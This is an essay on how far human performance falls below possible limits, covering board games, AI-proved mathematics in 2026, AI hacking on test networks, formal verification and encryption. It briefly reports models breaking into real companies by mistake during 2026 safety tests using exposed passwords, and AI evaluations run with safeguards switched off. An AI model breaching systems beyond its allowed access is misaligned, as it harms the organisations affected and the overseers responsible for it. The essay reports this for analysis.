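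The claim has three parts, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. A bound almost certainly exists, because for given tasks and starting expectations, no learner can get more out of the data than the data contain. But the bound limits how much a learner gets from each observation, so a machine that makes a thousand times as many observations can still end up knowing far more.

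The evidence that smart people are near the bound is weak. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell mostly disagrees with Chollet but accepts his claim that they are near it, because people solve about 85 percent of the puzzles in ARC, a test Chollet designed, while AI systems score much lower. That comparison is out of date, since OpenAI's o3 scored about 88 percent on the first version of ARC in December 2024. The puzzles were also chosen because people can solve them, so a high human score does not show that a better learner would need as many examples. People also fall well short of ideal in simpler tasks, where they use at most about half of the available evidence.

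A year before Chollet, the economist Noah Smith had similarly wondered whether people might be close to the maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and exercising judgment. In his example, Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but like any smart person when he recommends a place for lunch. That may be because nobody could do much better with so little information about a friend's tastes. Smith's version is easier to believe than Chollet's because it covers only some abilities.

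#### The first species to build a civilisation

One objection is that if intelligence evolved slowly in our ancestors, and civilisation began soon after it was high enough, then people are only just intelligent enough for civilisation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we are probably the stupidest species that could have started a technological civilisation, and that we started one because we got there first. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also close to the highest possible.

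*Limits to Learning* replies that people differ from chimpanzees mainly in how readily they imitate each other, which lets knowledge build up over generations. If so, a talent for copying set off civilisation, and we can't infer from its timing how efficiently a single brain learns. People with brains much like ours also lived for perhaps 200,000 years before anyone farmed, which suggests that civilisation needed more than intelligence.

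The essay understates the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees when it calls it "small to none". Researchers have raised chimpanzees among people and taught them signs for years, but none of the animals has learned grammar or arithmetic as a child does. Still, the reply weakens the objection. Civilisation's late arrival gives no reason to expect people to be near the bound, but it doesn't show how far below the bound they are.

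#### Problems that people did not evolve to solve

People may be nearly optimal only at the kinds of problems their ancestors faced. Towell bases this objection on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise argue that human intelligence seems general only because people can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but plays poorly compared with a computer.

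Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That may be true, but it does not support Chollet's claim, which is about how much data a learner needs.

MIRI gives a better reply, although it was arguing against Chollet at the time. The theorem includes worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, and ours is not like that. Here, a method that looks for simple patterns does well almost everywhere, which is why people could walk on the Moon without having evolved there. The theorem therefore does not prove that people are bad at unfamiliar problems. Chess shows that they can be, but finding out where else this is true takes separate evidence.

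#### What a notebook cannot do

Chollet claims that tools make up for people's limits. This holds up well for storage, but Towell objects that a notebook does not enlarge working memory, so someone who has written down 500 variables may still miss a pattern that involves all of them at once.

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people with experience in statistics to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others. The participants did worse with four interacting variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. All the information was on the page, so their difficulty did not come from having to remember it.

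Better notation can help only once someone has found a way to group the variables. Towell's example of a problem where this was hard is protein folding, in which thousands of parts affect one another. Biologists worked on it for decades with computers before DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict most structures well. Chollet could count AlphaFold as a tool, since people built it. But then the AI is solving the problem, and the claim that people with tools can keep up with AI would mean only that they can keep up by using AI themselves.

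Smith sees the same difficulty in groups. Scientists can pool what they know only by explaining it to each other, so they may all miss a pattern that is too diffuse to explain. He thinks language is one such pattern. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it and made little progress, while models learned to use it from examples, though no one could state what they had learned.

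### A measurement that would test the claim

Researchers could test Chollet's claim with tasks for which they can calculate the ideal learner's performance. Suppose a panel has 16 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of the switches in a hidden set are on. There are 65,536 possible sets. Seeing whether the lamp lights for a random setting of the switches rules out about half of the remaining sets, so about 20 examples are usually enough to identify the hidden one. If good human learners needed 80, their efficiency would be 20 ÷ 80, or 25 percent.

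The researchers would then vary the task. They could tell people in advance that the hidden set has only two switches, or five, or ten, and recalculate the ideal each time. They could also use other kinds of rules, including some about familiar things such as who is friends with whom. Some people would work from memory, some with a notebook and some with a computer. Everyone would need to know what kinds of rules were possible, so that nobody started with better expectations than the ideal learner. AI models could take the same test.

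If Chollet is right, smart people should need only a few more examples than the ideal learner in every version, at least when they have tools. If evolution prepared people only for certain problems, their efficiency should drop when the rule is about lamps instead of friends. If working memory is the obstacle, their efficiency should drop as the number of interacting switches rises, and a notebook should help only those who already know a method for solving the puzzle step by step. ARC can't be used to test these explanations in its present form, because nobody has calculated how many examples an ideal learner would need to solve its puzzles.

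## Board games and mathematics

It is easier to measure how far people fall short of the best possible performance in board games, because the rules determine exactly what perfect play achieves. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted on Noahpinion, say AI can far outdo people at chess. Mathematics now seems to be another area where it can.

### Perfect play

If a game has no dice or hidden cards, every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player to move, assuming both sides play perfectly. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one, two or three counters left, the player to move wins at once. With four left, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven left, the player to move wins by leaving four. Working backwards like this shows that the player to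 move loses if the number of counters is a multiple of four and wins otherwise, and anyone who knows this rule can play perfectly.

Computers have solved some much larger games. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers, with its 5 × 10^20 positions, is a draw when both sides play perfectly. The best human players were already close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games in over 40 years, and in 1992 he beat Schaeffer's program by four wins to two, with 33 draws.

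Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 positions, far too many to solve completely. But researchers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate to build endgame tables, which give the result with perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, about 424 trillion in all.

Even in endgames with few pieces, strong chess players play worse than tables of perfect moves. In the late 1970s, computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a king and queen against a king and rook, played by a computer using one of these tables. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, and the rules allowed 50, but Browne failed. After studying the endgame, he tried again from another position and won on the last move allowed. Some seven-piece endgames take more than 500 moves to win, even with perfect play.

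### The rating gap in chess

Chess ratings predict results. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, their expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and the best chess programs are at about 3,650 on lists that rank computers. For a gap of about 800 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 1 percent, which is equivalent to two draws and 98 losses in 100 games. This figure is rough because programs earn their ratings by playing each other, and the two scales may no longer match. The last major match between a world champion and a program was in 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz.

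A rating gap also doesn't show how close the stronger side is to perfect play. From the normal starting position, the best programs draw nearly all their games against each other, so organisers make them start from openings that favour one side. Most experts believe chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, the programs may have little room to improve their results from the normal start, though they could still get better at winning difficult positions.

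Handicaps give another measure. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo, which started each game without a knight, 5–1. Komodo's 800-point lead in rating was not enough to make up for the missing knight.

### Go before and after 2016

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 intersections, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones, two of which are worth a lead of roughly 20 points.

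Before 2016, Go professionals commonly guessed they would need two to four extra stones to beat a perfect player. In a popular story, one champion said he would take three against God, and four if his life depended on it. Hideyuki Fujisawa, a leading Japanese player, was less confident, saying that if God knew 100 things about Go, he himself knew about six.

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Less than two years later, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, another top player, a two-stone handicap and won. Professionals now generally think they need a handicap of two or three stones against the strongest programs. Many once expected to need about that much against a perfect player, and the programs have kept improving.

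In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality had changed little for more than 60 years, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more new moves, and these were better than those of earlier years. For example, professionals began to invade corners early in the game, which teachers had long discouraged.

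So the long plateau before 2016 was well below the ceiling, even though some of the most dedicated players in the world had spent their lives on the game. They lacked, among other things, knowledge that people could learn once they had programs to study.

#### How to beat a superhuman program

Strong Go programs are still far from perfect play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it lost to amateurs.

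The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until the ring can no longer be saved, and loses a large part of the board. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

The team later tested three ways to defend Go programs. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. A program can therefore beat every professional in ordinary games and still have weaknesses that a beginner could learn to see. Ratings don't reflect these weaknesses because they average results against the program's usual opponents.

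### What limits mathematics

Mathematics has no perfect score, because there is always another theorem to prove, but some limits apply to both people and machines. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and that a machine could list leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians have also known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every equation in whole numbers, whether it has a whole-number solution.

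Other statements have proofs that are very hard to find. If each step of a proof offers 20 reasonable ways to continue, there are about 10^65 possible sequences of 50 steps, far more than any computer could try. A prover that could narrow the choice to two at each step, without discarding the right one, would have only about 10^15 sequences to search. Good judgement about what to try next therefore helps much more than faster hardware. Nobody knows how good that judgement can get, so nobody can calculate how close the best mathematicians are to the limit of what can be proved in a given amount of time.

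### What AI proved in 2026

The most direct evidence that humans are far from the limits of mathematical ability comes from a new internal model that OpenAI began training on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems. The pace surprised the company's own mathematicians.

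On 6 October, OpenAI announced a much larger set of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers on 372 of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics.

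About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A computer accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended.

#### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October results is the AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture concerns optimization problems for which even a good approximation is hard to find. Suppose you want to divide a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite teams. A standard method always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best division does. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can solve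 every case of an NP-hard problem. If they are right, no AI system can quickly guarantee a higher percentage in every case.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof relies on a completely new and bizarre construction. She had expected a more natural one to work, and still thinks it might.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is off by at most roughly 10^12.

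In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, which limits the error for primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), or 10^21 in this example. Leech and colleagues describe this as the first time anyone had excluded a whole strip of the region where the hypothesis might fail.

The full proof followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A week earlier, forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected a solution around 2035.

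The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within about a day:

1. They confirmed that the statement was the standard one in Mathlib, which experts had already examined.
2. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several proof-checking programs accepted the proof. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

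#### The invariant subspace problem

If you spin a globe, the line through its poles stays where it is. In any finite number of dimensions, a linear transformation (a rotation is one example) always leaves at least one line in place if complex numbers are allowed. The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, a kind of space with infinitely many dimensions that physicists use in quantum mechanics. There, a transformation might leave no smaller part of the space in place, not even one with infinitely many dimensions.

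*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts mathematicians' decades of attempts to settle whether every transformation of a Hilbert space leaves some part of it in place. In 1954 and 1973, they proved that large classes of transformations do. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found transformations that do not, but only in more general kinds of space. Two specialists announced in 2013 that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, but withdrew their proof after other mathematicians found a gap. Enflo also argued in 2023 that the answer was yes, but the field never accepted his argument.

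The answer is no. On 14 November 2026, an internal version of Claude found a transformation that leaves no such part in place, and Anthropic published the proof on 2 December. The five-page paper builds the transformation as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite spaces, then shows that any part left in place would lead to a contradiction.

A computer can't confirm that a formal statement means what people think it does, so independent checkers examined this one. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the statement matched the Hilbert-space problem, and three separate proof-checking programs accepted the proof.

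### What the length of a proof shows

The five-page proof is strong evidence that there is room to improve on human mathematicians. Specialists had looked for decades without finding it, and some had been trying to prove the opposite. Yet it was short enough for people to follow, and a specialist with the right idea could have written it in a few days.

Blind search would not have found it either. Five pages hold around 12,000 characters. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^12,000 plausible texts of that length, a number with more than 3,600 digits. To find the right one, Claude had to make good choices about what to try.

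The paper builds on recent work. On 5 November, Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results on a related but easier problem, and it had the full proof nine days later. Human specialists could have read the same result, although they had hundreds of others to read. So people had less time to find the last step than the age of the problem suggests, but they had also missed the earlier step, which another AI system found.

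One short proof doesn't show that most open problems have short answers. The October papers on the Riemann zeta function and on equations with fractional solutions are 199 and 62 pages long.

Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary prose and passed 250,000 pages, which he called an unreadable travesty. Reading it at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. Nobody could have produced such a proof by hand, so here the machine's advantage also includes its ability to keep a huge argument consistent. But 250,000 pages is only an upper limit on how long the proof needs to be. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, and if they get it down to 100 pages, this will also turn out to be a case of people missing something they could have written.

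### Better search, wider knowledge or more attempts

The source of the AI systems' advantage matters because people could copy some kinds of advantage more easily than others. If the systems won only by making more attempts, a larger number of mathematicians might have done as well. The number of attempts probably explains some of the October results. No mathematician attempts 4,000 problems across most areas of the subject, and some of those problems may have had few people working on them.

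However, the model didn't need many attempts at each problem. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. They also note that 90 of the solved problems are on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics, so the model did not solve only unimportant problems.

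Wider knowledge clearly helped. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Alpöge also began by combining two quite different ideas. A model trained on most published mathematics is more likely to have both parts of such a combination available than a person who has specialised in one of them.

The Unique Games proof is harder to explain this way, because its central construction was unlike those experts had been using. The model's advantage there looks more like better search, meaning better judgement about which unfamiliar ideas to pursue. Only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't yet measure how much each advantage contributed. OpenAI could find out by giving the model the same problems and restricting its reading to one field, or by varying the number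 of attempts.

The Riemann proof also involved a great deal of human help. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found it alone, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. In his own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the two ideas and found the right setting for them, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

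Marcus may be right about this proof, but it still shows that mathematicians without AI had fallen well short of what was possible. The October results and the invariant subspace proof are better evidence of what AI can do with little human guidance.

### Unsolved problems and unread proofs

OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems and fully solved about 6 percent. Some of the unsolved problems may be unprovable, or may need proofs that no one could find in a reasonable time. Others may only need a better model or more than a few hours of computing. So the failures don't show how close current AI is to the limit of what is possible.

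Some of the successes were also small in size. Aaronson reports that the October results include the first method for multiplying large numbers to beat a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Its running time grows in proportion to

n × (log n)^0.9999999999999

give or take a few nines, instead of n × log n. Even for numbers with a trillion digits, this formula would save less than a trillionth of the work. People had been wrong about where the limit was, but nobody will multiply faster as a result.

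A more basic objection is that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, not proving theorems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. They also said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

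The October papers are good evidence for their view. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. A human proof of the same theorem would probably have taught other mathematicians more, at least at first.

This objection is about the purpose of mathematics and does not weaken the evidence of headroom. It also matters less for AI risk, since a machine may be able to use a result that no person understands. But explaining an idea so that others can build on it is also a skill, and a Lean proof does not measure it.

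### How a system can train past the human level

Proofs and board games are *checkable tasks*, meaning that their answers can be verified cheaply and reliably. Finding an answer may still be very hard. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors. His audience could check the result with one long multiplication.

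A system that learns only by copying people has trouble getting far beyond them. The first version of AlphaGo began by studying 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs, and learned to predict their next move 57 percent of the time. If it had predicted every move correctly, it would have copied their mistakes too, so to get much better it had to learn which moves led to wins.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. It started with random moves and repeated a simple cycle:

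1. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search looks ahead from the most promising suggestions, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules settle who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search chose and its estimates are closer to the actual result.

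The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn improves the network again. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. No one had to know what good play looked like, because the rules were enough to determine the winner.

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can judge a model's attempts, as the rules do in a board game. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and Lean accepts three. Training makes the kinds of steps in those three more likely, so perhaps ten succeed next time, and the model can move on to harder problems. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This process has no built-in limit at the level of human experts,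 because Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not a person could have found it.

The method has two main weaknesses. If all 100 attempts fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so it needs problems it can solve at least occasionally. Training also has to include the situations that will matter later. KataGo, for example, had learned mostly from games against itself and rarely met opponents who tried to surround a ring of its stones.

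The investor Clifford Sosin argues on Noahpinion that AI does well at coding and mathematics partly because their answers are practical to verify, and that most of what matters in the world is impractical to verify. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the more worrying conclusion that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", which includes improving AI itself.

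They agree that checking makes the difference, but disagree about how many important tasks allow it. The time each check takes also matters. A computer can test a short program in a fraction of a second and can verify proofs about software much as it verifies a theorem, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. If each check takes a month in a laboratory, a model using the same method and running one experiment at a time would learn from only 12 attempts a year.

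## Breaking into computer systems

A break-in, like a proof, is easy to check, because an attacker either gets in or doesn't. AI systems can therefore practise by trial and error. Unlike mathematics, which never runs out of theorems to prove, hacking is limited by the flaws in a particular system, such as mistakes in a program, careless settings or staff who fall for a trick. Against a system with no flaws, the best possible hacker would do no better than a beginner. How far machines can surpass human hackers depends on how many flaws people haven't found, and defenders can reduce that number.

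### How many flaws are left to find

Security experts disagree about whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw leaves attackers with noticeably fewer ways in if a program has ten, but makes almost no difference if it has 10,000. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Dan Geer, who thought flaws scarce enough for a buyer to corner the market in them, and Bruce Schneier, who thought them plentiful but unevenly spread. The paper concludes that any modern software in use always has more flaws to find. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile these views. Flaws may be sparse in any one program, but the world has so much code, and it changes so fast, that attackers never run out of them.

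A method that biologists use to count fish can roughly estimate the number of flaws in a single program. Suppose one team finds 30 flaws, and a second team working separately finds 20, including 10 of the first team's 30. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a third of all the flaws. Since it found 20, the total is probably about 60. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, because both teams will then find the same easy ones.

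AI models have found many unfixed flaws even in well-tested software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla had already fixed 22 found by an older model. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said it had seen no flaws that an elite human researcher could not have found. The model's advantage was in how many flaws it found and how quickly it found them.

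The same model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes curl as one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and other AI tools had already searched it for flaws. Curl may have few flaws left, or this model may be unable to find the ones that remain.

Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported. In May 2026 the number was 262 percent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free AI use for this work, so part of the rise may come from more searching rather than better searching.

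### The AI Security Institute's test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on *cyber ranges*. These are simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help, which takes a long chain of steps. AISI had published these results by December 2026:

| Network | Published | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
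| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

(A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated fault.)

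The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small, weakly defended networks, and AISI deliberately built a way into each, so success was always possible. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building it with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to find a way in that the designers had not intended. They did this by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

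GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheaper and faster than GPT-6 Astra. It took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit how far the public versions will help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked the most recent security updates.

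The result therefore doesn't show that a model could get into a well-guarded company from outside without anyone noticing. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), because these models can probably do more than the test required.

AI models still fail at some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the model succeeded at 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard and none of those rated Elite. When a model fails against a real product, it may have missed a way in, or there may have been none to find.

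### How the models compare with human hackers

AISI has not published a human result for Zero Energy. Some news coverage contrasted the five hours of the fastest AI run with the five months it took to build the network, but building a network is a different job from breaking into it. For The Last Ones, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours.

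AISI has better data on how long people take to do shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and had experts estimate the times for the rest. Only six take people eight hours or more, and few people have attempted those under timed conditions. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six on every attempt. The best models can therefore match working experts on tasks that take people up to about a day, at least on the kinds AISI uses. Nobody has measured the models against the best human teams, which may spend months on one target.

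Still, $168 would pay a professional tester for perhaps an hour. If AISI is even roughly right that a person would need 20 hours for the much easier network, no human team could break into Zero Energy for anything close to that.

Beginners have gained the most. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people had eight hours to solve hacking puzzles using AI chatbots from August 2025. Even participants with some security background found the harder puzzles very difficult. Today's AI agents let people with no such background solve all of them.

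### Attacks outside the laboratory

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and had cut their costs, but the agency said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones.

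This is compatible with the Zero Energy result. Attackers have no reason to learn difficult techniques when simple ones work, and many organisations are slow to fix well-known flaws. The models that broke into real companies by mistake during safety tests in the summer of 2026 also mostly used basic methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords. Real attacks so far show how much damage easier hacking can do, but they are poor evidence of how capable an AI attacker could be, because few targets have required much skill.

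### How defenders can lower the ceiling

Defenders can fix flaws, remove unused features and divide a network so that a break-in at one point does not give access to the rest. Each of these measures reduces the most that any attacker can achieve, including attackers more capable than any that exist today. Mathematicians and chess players have no comparable way to limit a stronger rival.

Fixing flaws helps most when few are left, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its makers fix 900. If an attacker independently finds 20 of the original 1,000 at random, the chance that all 20 are already fixed is about

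0.9^20 ≈ 12 percent

If the makers fix 998, it rises to 96 percent. The last hundred fixes do far more good than the first 900. AI that finds nearly every flaw could therefore help defenders a great deal if they use it before attackers do.

Finding flaws is now often easier than getting them fixed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations Mythos Preview to help them secure important software. According to a diagram on the Shostack + Friends Blog, 23,019 findings in the project's early months had led to only 88 published advisories, with 1,006 flaws still waiting for a fix. People have to confirm each flaw, repair it without breaking anything else and get users to install the update. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor argues that repairing flaws one at a time can't keep up.

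Attackers also have fewer people to satisfy. Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A hospital can't let an AI agent experiment on the systems that keep its patients alive, but a criminal loses little if an agent crashes the target's computers.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

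Testing shows only that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, and trying a billion of them every second would take 10^22 years. *Formal verification* covers all of them at once with a mathematical proof:

1. Someone states precisely what the program must always or never do. For example, it must never read past the end of a list.
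2. A person or an AI model proves that the code obeys the statement. If a line of code reads item number i from a list of n items, the proof has to show that i is between 1 and n whenever the program reaches that line.
3. A proof-checking program confirms every step.

Formal verification is too slow for most software when people write the proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI models that can write long mathematical proofs could make verification much faster.

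A proof rules out only the errors that its statement covers. The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything in a full description of how it should behave, but a proof can also be much narrower. Suppose someone proves that a library, which is a collection of code that other programs reuse, cannot cause a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as the program using it does one thing at a time and follows the library's instructions. That leaves out:

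- larger inputs;
- programs that do several things at once;
- programs that use the library incorrectly;
- other kinds of mistake, such as showing one customer's records to another;
- faults in the chip, or in the software that translates the code for it;
- people who give away their passwords.

As with theorems in Lean, the statement being proved can also be wrong. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986) included a proof that a short program for searching a sorted list was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, an engineer at Google, pointed out that the standard version in the Java programming language failed on very long lists. To find the middle of the list, the program added two positions, and the sum could exceed the largest number the computer could store. Bentley had proved the program correct only for numbers with no upper limit.

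Even so, a proof can rule out an error, which no amount of searching can do. If the statement is right and the hardware works as assumed, no attacker, however intelligent, can cause that error.

### Codes that no intelligence can break

Encryption most clearly shows the difference between a limit that is mathematically proven and one that people only hope exists. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon proved that a cipher called the *one-time pad* is unbreakable. The sender and receiver share a secret list of coin tosses, one for each bit of the message. The sender flips each bit whose toss was heads and leaves the rest unchanged. The receiver uses the same list to undo the flips.

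Suppose an eavesdropper already believes that a certain bit is 90 percent likely to be 0, and then intercepts a 1. Either the bit was 0 and the sender flipped it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or it was 1 and the sender left it alone, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The chance that it was 0 is therefore

0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05) = 90 percent

which is what the eavesdropper believed before. Shannon called this *perfect secrecy*. An ideal observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the intercepted message except its length.

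The guarantee holds only if the tosses are random, secret and never reused. In the 1940s American codebreakers read parts of many Soviet messages because the Soviet Union had reused some of its pads. An attacker can also steal the message from the sender's computer before encryption.

Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs a key at least as long as the message, which is impractical for most purposes. Everyday ciphers use short keys and rely on *computational security*, meaning that an attacker could break them in principle, but doing so would take far too long. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. A machine making a billion billion guesses per second would take about ten trillion years to try them all.

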